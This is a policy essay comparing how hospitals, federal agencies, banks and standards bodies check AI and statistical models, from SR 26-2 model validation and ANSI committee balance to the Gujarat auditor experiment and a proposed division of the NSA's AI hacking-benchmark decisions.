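The VA, which runs hospitals, labels more AI systems high-impact than any other agency. But VA OIG's *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026), by the department's inspector general, found that the VA hadn't given that label to two general-purpose chatbots that its clinicians use to draft notes and summarise patients' care. It had given the label to a dedicated note-taking tool with similar functions. VA leaders compared the chatbots to search engines and stressed that each user was responsible for checking the output. But the VA had no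 way to identify which notes clinicians had used a chatbot to write, so it couldn't readily spot a pattern of errors.

The rules changed some behaviour. The VA told FedScoop that it had complied, and its updated inventory covers the safeguards for 90 high-impact systems in use. It withdrew four others, at least temporarily. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended anything that fell short. Homeland Security retired "Hurricane Score", which since 2019 had rated how likely immigrants were to abscond, but it didn't say whether the rules were the reason. An agency that judges itself may do so more carefully when it has to publish something by a deadline.

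### Effective challenge inside a bank

Banks have long used statistical models to decide who gets a loan and to estimate their own losses. In 2011 the Federal Reserve issued guidance, SR 11-7, that asked banks to subject their models to "effective challenge". The reviewers needed the competence to find a model's faults, enough influence to get them fixed, and incentives to look for them.

In April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced the earlier guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, keeps the idea of effective challenge and describes its three conditions as expertise, independence and enough standing in the organisation to bring about change.

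Suppose a bank's lending department wants a new model to predict which borrowers will default. Its managers explain the business to the developers and may help them test the model. Validators with no reason to want it approved then examine its assumptions and data, normally before anyone uses it. Once it is running, they compare its predictions with what happens. If the model predicted that 2% of a group would default and 4% did, the validators might ask the developers to recalibrate it, or limit its use until they do. Internal auditors check that the validators are doing this work properly, but don't repeat it themselves.

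The bank still judges its own models, but the department that wants a model doesn't have the final say. This is close to the Navy's arrangement for submarines, except that the guidance gives validators influence rather than an explicit veto. It also lets a bank use a model before validation if the need is urgent, with closer monitoring or limits on its use.

SR 26-2 also treats the rigour of a validation as more important than the validators' position in the organisation. NASA's weak safety offices show that a separate department does not guarantee effective checks. But a bank could read SR 26-2 as permission to put validators under a manager who wants the model approved, even though the guidance warns about such conflicts of interest.

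Bank supervisors provide a limited outside check. They won't criticize a bank just for ignoring the guidance, but they can act if poor handling of models leads the bank to break the law or follow "unsafe or unsound practices". An examiner who finds that nobody has validated an important model therefore has to connect that failure to a legal violation or an unsafe or unsound practice.

The SR 26-2 guidance on model risk management is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly, so banks have to decide for themselves how to control them. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) reports that the agencies that issued the guidance plan to ask for information about both technologies.

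It is hard to say how well effective challenge works because banks seldom publish their validation reports and supervisors keep most examination findings confidential. Outsiders therefore have no evidence comparable to the Michigan study of Epic's model.

The system also mostly protects the bank. SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". A model that approves bad borrowers costs the bank money, and the validators will see the defaults. If a model rejects a good borrower, the bank loses a little profit, but the borrower may lose the chance to buy a house. The validators usually can't see this mistake, because nobody finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Fair-lending laws deal with some of this harm, but even excellent validators could miss much of it.

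### Who can overrule the user?

| User | Who checks the system | Who inside can stop it | Who outside can step in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital | Its own staff, sometimes with the vendor | A committee or department head, if the hospital gives them that power | The FDA, if the product counts as a medical device |
| Civilian agency | The agency, including a reviewer who didn't develop the system | The chief AI officer, who can also waive safeguards | OMB, which receives reports; inspectors general, who make recommendations |
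| Bank | Validators with no stake in approving the model | Validators, if they have enough standing | Supervisors, if the bank breaks the law or takes unsafe risks |

*Checks on AI in three kinds of organisation.*

Banks have the strongest arrangement on paper, at least for traditional models. They separate the people who want a model from those who judge it, and an outside body with legal powers can step in if that fails. A hospital could copy the separation by giving someone outside the sepsis team the power to switch off the alert. Outside supervision would be harder to copy, because the supervisor would need to understand hundreds of different tools.

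OMB oversees agencies from outside, but it also wants them to adopt AI faster. In M-25-21, it tells them both to protect the public and to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements." Inspectors general aren't responsible for speeding up adoption. They can't order an agency to do anything, yet the SBA accepted all six of its inspector general's recommendations, and the VA agreed with one to evaluate its chatbots as high-impact. After an early warning in January, the VA had also begun work on a way to report safety problems involving AI. But the inspectors stepped in only after clinicians were using the chatbots and the SBA's pilot had begun.

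Hospitals face the weakest outside check on how they use most of their predictive AI, yet they have produced the best public evidence. The Michigan researchers couldn't make any other hospital drop Epic's model, but publishing their results gave other hospitals a reason to run their own checks and Epic a reason to improve the product. Epic's second version has done better in outside tests, perhaps partly because of the criticism.

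Of the three systems, only the one for agencies explicitly gives affected people a chance to contest what the AI did to them. In practice, this right can be limited. The State Department's updated inventory had no information about appeals for either of its remaining high-impact systems. The Transportation Security Administration classed a new screening tool as high-impact but said an appeal process was "not applicable". A policy lawyer at the Center for Democracy & Technology told FedScoop that the tool could lead to someone being detained or stopped from travelling.

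## Which arrangements combine expertise with independence?

Hospitals and civilian agencies mostly choose their own safety standards, run their own tests, decide whether a system meets the standards, and review their own decisions. Other arrangements give one or more of these four jobs to someone else and are meant to keep the user's knowledge available.

### Committees that limit each group's share

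The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits organisations that write voluntary US standards. Under its rules (ANSI, 2025), a committee's members fall into interest categories, and the organisation running the committee must consider at least producers, users and general interest. For safety standards, the traditional test of balance is that "no single interest category constitutes more than one-third of the membership". For other standards, no category may have a majority.

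Under this rule, the user no longer has sole control over writing the measure and threshold. Users still take part, and the organisation must actively seek their views, if possible from people with technical knowledge. The rule doesn't cover who tests a product or who decides whether it passes.

A public agency can count as a user too. ISHN's *Participate in the ISEA standard consensus process* describes the categories for safety equipment standards. Agencies that regulate a product have their own category, while agencies that use it are grouped with the other users. On an AI committee with the same categories, the NSA, as a user, would share at most a third of the seats with hospitals and banks.

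The voting rule matters as much as how the seats are divided. In an example ANSI gives, a standard passes if most members vote and at least two-thirds of those voting approve. Suppose a committee has four users, four producers and four other members. The users can't pass a standard alone, and if everybody votes they can't block one either, because the other eight members are exactly two-thirds. But the users and producers together can pass a standard that everyone else opposes. This is a real danger with AI, since a hospital and its vendor may both want a lenient standard. ANSI lists "directly affected public" as an optional extra category. If each of four categories had three seats, users and producers would have only half the votes and need support from somebody else.

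The one-third limit is also less strict than it looks. A committee that exceeds it has to try to recruit people from other groups, and ANSI can approve a different formula. Nobody has to check whether one group dominated the process unless an interested party complains in writing. Interested parties can at least ask for each member's name, affiliation and category, so they can count how many seats each group holds.

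### Who writes Europe's AI standards?

The European Union's AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk AI, such as systems used in education or critical infrastructure, and leaves the technical details to standards. Two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards through a joint committee, JTC 21. Once the European Commission has approved a standard and cited it in the EU's official journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the Act. For most high-risk systems, the company checks its own compliance, which makes the committee's choices especially important.

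Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) identified 143 people who said online that they worked on the committee. Of these, 55% represented corporations (54 people) or consultancies (24), 16% came from universities and think tanks (23), and 9% came from civil society (13). Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, and people who mention their committee work online may not be typical. But the European Commission (2025) also acknowledged that most of the more than 200 experts taking part came from industry. Euronews (2025) reported the same group's figures for three national committees working on AI, where corporate interests accounted for 56% of the experts in France, 50% in the UK and 58% in the Netherlands.

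In February 2026 the European Commission gave a different breakdown to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. The membership may have changed, or people from companies may have been less likely to answer. "Independents" could also include consultants whom the campaigners counted with industry. Outsiders can't check these explanations, because the results are on a private platform and the official list of members doesn't give their employers.

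None of these figures separates developers from users. A medical device company may sell AI, while a telecoms company may only buy it. Corporations alone made up 38% of the campaigners' sample. That would exceed ANSI's limit if they all had the same interest, but they probably don't.

Counting people can also understate a company's influence. A multinational can join the national delegations of several countries where it has offices. One anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about people from seven countries who voiced very similar opinions and turned out to "have the same line manager". A limit on users' seats would need to count employers and paying clients, or a large user body could get around it the same way.

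The Commission opposes applying its expert groups' conflict-of-interest rules to JTC 21, because the rules would exclude AI providers and the committee would lose much of its expertise. That is a good reason to let those companies stay, but members could still disclose who pays them. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (November 2026) found no maladministration, but suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more openness.

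Deadlines can weaken a balanced committee as well. CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 Task Group Inclusiveness' *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) describes a fast-track procedure from October 2025, which uses small drafting groups and skips the usual formal vote. The standards were late, so there was a reason to hurry, but a consumer group with a handful of experts will find it harder than Microsoft to follow several small groups at once.

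### Auditors whom the factory doesn't choose

The best evidence for any of these arrangements comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many factories with high pollution potential must submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory normally chooses and pays its own auditor, so an auditor who reports bad news may lose the customer. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system in a two-year randomised experiment with the state regulator (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

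The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average, which was less than it cost to take the measurements properly.
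- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random 20% of the readings again.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. Auditors put 73% of their readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, while only 19% of the engineers' readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

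The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at plants under the old one, and the dirtiest plants had improved the most.

Auditing firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution when the factory wasn't choosing and paying them. So the improvement didn't come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. This supports Stigler's advice to change what people get rewarded for.

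The experiment doesn't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. They think the changes depend on each other. For example, random re-checks do less good if factories can still hire the most lenient auditor. The changes also didn't end false reporting, since 39% of particle readings under the new system were still just below the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

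The Gujarat experiment changed only the testing. The regulator still set the limits and decided whom to punish, and in the year before the study it had cut off the water or electricity of about 10% of the plants. An honest test of an AI system would achieve less if nobody acted on the result. The researchers also raised the money for the central pool themselves, which leaves open who would pay for a permanent one.

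A group of hospitals could copy most of this by paying into a common fund, which would assign an outside statistician to each hospital's sepsis alert and have a second team repeat one analysis in five. The fund would need to choose the definition of sepsis and the statistic beforehand, or two honest teams could get very different results. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund AI evaluators, which could similarly separate the tester from the company under test.

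### Assessors with security clearances

Random assignment is harder for a classified test, because few outsiders are allowed to see it. In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed using federally funded research and development centres, which do research for government sponsors but are run by universities, non-profits or companies. It suggested four: the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, a MITRE centre for national security engineering, and a computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses.

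The Defense Department would choose qualified centres to act as outside assessors under the June order. Federal agencies with clearances would still make the final decision. The model is FedRAMP, a programme in which outside assessors check the security of cloud services before the government authorises their use. The proposal would move much of the testing away from the NSA and give others a chance to find errors in its benchmark, but it wouldn't necessarily take the final decision away from the NSA.

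The centres already have secure buildings, cleared staff and government contracts. Their agreements with sponsors restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI developers. The Federation concludes that the centres have no stake in whether a model gets the label.

The centres are independent of the developers but not of the Defense Department, which includes the NSA and wants to use the models. The NSA sponsors the computing centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses. Another proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, notes that the Software Engineering Institute's mission is to help bring "new capabilities" into the department. A centre that publicly embarrassed its sponsor might worry about its next contract. The Pentagon test office learned how much such contracts matter when its staff lost access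 to test data for two months.

The objection is stronger for the reliability tests under NSPM-11 than for the hacking test. A research centre wouldn't get early access to models for spying, so it has less reason than the NSA to label too many models in the hacking test, though it might do so to please its sponsor. In the reliability tests, a centre whose mission is to help the department adopt technology may share the department's wish for quick approval. The Federation's plan therefore suits the hacking test better than the reliability tests.

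The Aerospace Corporation, which checks rockets, runs a similar centre under military sponsorship. This precedent is only partly reassuring, because a failed rocket destroys the sponsor's own satellite, whereas a wrongly flagged message mostly harms people other than the sponsor.

The Federation's proposed National AI Laboratory would answer to the Commerce Department, which would avoid dependence on the Pentagon. A small version might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, and recent centres have taken about 18 months to set up. Moving the tests there would remove the NSA's mission bias but introduce another, because the plan expects the laboratory to support exports of American AI, which would give it a reason to judge American developers leniently.

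Two cheaper safeguards could make the existing centres more independent. The government could give them multi-year contracts that the NSA couldn't end early, and it could require them to send each full report to the NSA, CISA and Congress's intelligence committees at the same time.

### Advice without a vote

Users can also advise on a safety standard without deciding it. A police force, for example, would explain how its officers use face matches and how many leads they would lose with a higher threshold, and somebody else would set the threshold. There is little evidence that this works. Li couldn't test it on her grant reviewers, and in the economic model, removing the expert's vote changes little unless the decision-maker also has test results from another source.

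Europe's standards committee, JTC 21, uses a variant of this arrangement. Seven Commission officials take part as observers. They explain the law and comment on drafts, but they don't write the standards or vote. They still have influence because the Commission, unlike a nurse or soldier who advises a committee, can later refuse to approve a standard. For example, it ruled that an existing international standard for managing AI didn't meet the Act's requirement for quality management, partly because the standard used a different concept of risk.

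ANSI's procedure for objections is one way to stop a committee from ignoring its advisers. The organisation developing the standard must try to resolve each objection and tell the objector in writing what it did and why. It must also report unresolved objections to the members, who can then change their votes. A similar duty would have required the Ministry of Defence to answer the warning about the Nimrod force instead of dismissing it as crew-room comment.

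### Minimum requirements and published criteria

Users can sometimes keep control of the threshold if an outside body limits their choice, as the fixed ceiling did in the economic model. For instance, a health regulator could require every sepsis alert system to catch a minimum share of cases among the hospital's own patients, and let each hospital choose its threshold within that limit.

Such limits can fail in at least two ways. The user may be able to waive them, as the AI officers of US civilian agencies can, or they may be too vague to limit anything. The AI Act requires the remaining risk from a high-risk system to be "acceptable", but it doesn't specify how much risk that is. This leaves much of the decision to the standards committee, even though the requirement appears to come from outside.

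Classified tests make it harder to see whether a user has respected a limit. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points to export controls as a precedent. For decades the US government has published thresholds for sensitive products, such as encryption key length or computer performance, while keeping its assessment methods secret. She wants the government to publish which kinds of capability can trigger a designation, what evidence it requires and how the NSA director decides.

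The published part could include a threshold for the amount of computing used to train a model. An earlier US rule set it at 10²⁶ operations, and the EU sets it at 10²⁵, a tenth as much. A developer can predict how much computing a model will use before training ends. But this amount is a poor measure of hacking ability, because better algorithms need less computing and a little further training can add dangerous skills. De Mooy would therefore use it only to help decide which models need closer testing. A developer could still stay just below the threshold, so the government would also need to test some smaller models.

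Civilian testers combine public programmes with private test data. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a NIST scheme that uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. The same approach would let the NSA publish a rule for who gets tested without publishing the score that makes a model "covered".

Publishing criteria lets outsiders notice when the user who holds the four jobs breaks its own rules, though it doesn't move any of those jobs. Published criteria are most lacking for "trusted partners", the organisations that get early access to powerful models. De Mooy says there are roughly 100 of them and no published criteria for choosing them. The Federation wants NIST to write and publish those criteria after consulting the NSA and CISA. This would be easier than almost any other change here.

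### Review by auditors and Congress

Later review lets the user decide first and gives someone else the power to examine the results. Inspectors general have done such reviews at the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration, and an inspector with the right clearances could check the NSA's determinations too.

Such reviews are slow. The Ombudsman took 16 months to decide Corporate Europe Observatory's July 2025 complaint about JTC 21, and an AI developer may release several models in that time. Reviewers also depend on records, so De Mooy proposes that agencies be required to notify an inspector general or Congress if they fail to report. If an agency kept failing to report, its authority would expire unless Congress renewed it.

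In *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, Tucker (2026) reported that lawmakers had criticized the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy. De Mooy discusses two bills from 2026. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require more transparency, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems. The AI Incident Reporting Act would make the Commerce Department tell congressional leaders and the relevant committees when it receives a report of a serious incident.

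The audits would do more than incident reports to address the problem of judges who have a stake in the result, because an incident report comes only after somebody has noticed harm. But auditing a developer is different from auditing the government's own test, so a law meant to check the NSA would need to give auditors access to the benchmark, the scores and the reasons for each determination.

Congress could also create an independent authority to test and perhaps license advanced models. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that only Congress can establish and fund one. A president can reassign duties among existing agencies much faster, but can also reverse those changes.

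### Dividing the NSA's benchmark

If the government wanted to keep using the NSA's knowledge of hacking but give the agency less control over the result, it could divide the four jobs as follows.

| Job | Under the June order | Proposed change | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing the measure and threshold | Three departments develop the benchmark, and the NSA director appears to set the threshold | The NSA and outside assessors write the tasks, and a mixed panel sets the threshold | More people know the threshold |
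| Running the tests | No outside tester required | One research centre runs the tests and another repeats a fifth of them | Staff and computing |
| Making the determination | NSA director, on the likely reading | Head of CISA, after hearing from the NSA | Time, and new staff at CISA |
| Reviewing it later | No appeal for developers | Inspectors general and the intelligence committees, with yearly public totals | Some disclosure |

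*One way to divide the work on the hacking benchmark.*

The panel could have nine members with security clearances. Three would come from agencies that use the models for spying or military work, including the NSA. Three would come from organisations that attackers might target, such as the Treasury, a bank and a power company. The other three would be scientists with no stake in the result. Setting the threshold would take six votes, so the spy agencies and the military couldn't do it alone. Developers would have no seats because they could use the threshold to avoid review, but they could comment on the published criteria. CISA would stay off the panel because its head would apply the threshold.

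The NSA would still write many of the test tasks, because its staff probably know best what a dangerous attack looks like. The research centres would add their own. Since there are few models, repeating a fifth of the tasks for every model would make more sense than re-checking one model in five.

Repeating those tasks would lengthen testing by up to 20%, or less if the two centres worked in parallel. CISA would then need time to read the results and any objection from the NSA. A fixed deadline would limit the delay. De Mooy would let a model be released when the time runs out unless the government invokes a specific legal power to restrict it. That protects developers from endless review, but it could allow the release of a dangerous model because the testers were short of staff. Existing centres could start much sooner than a new one, but the government would still have to change their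 contracts and clear the panel's members.

Thirty assessors would cost roughly $5.6 million a year, more than half of the $10 million budget of the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. This estimate is based on the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million, or $186,000 per person. The real figure would probably be higher, because the assessors would need a lot of computing power and AI companies often pay people with new doctorates twice the maximum salary of most government workers.

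CISA is the weakest part of this plan. By June 2026 the administration had cut its staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center. Unless CISA hired people who understood the tests, its head would have to approve whatever the research centres or the NSA recommended. CISA and the NSA also both answer to the president, so splitting responsibility between them would do little against pressure from the White House.

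The tasks and the model would be somewhat harder to keep secret. The panel could work from descriptions of the tasks and sample results, but both research centres would need the tasks themselves and access to the model. Running the model on government computers would increase the risk of its theft, and running it on the developer's computers might expose the tasks to the developer.

The NSA might also leave out of the benchmark a hacking technique that it wanted to keep to itself. The benchmark could then understate the hacking ability of a model that had learned the technique, and outside assessors might not know what was missing. The agency could at least tell a few cleared members of Congress's intelligence committees about such omissions.

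If the president refused to move the determination, the NSA director could keep it but would have to explain in writing, with a copy to the committees, any decision that differed from the research centre's finding. This would cost little and need no new decision-maker, but it would help only if someone on the committees had the time and technical knowledge to question the director's reasons.
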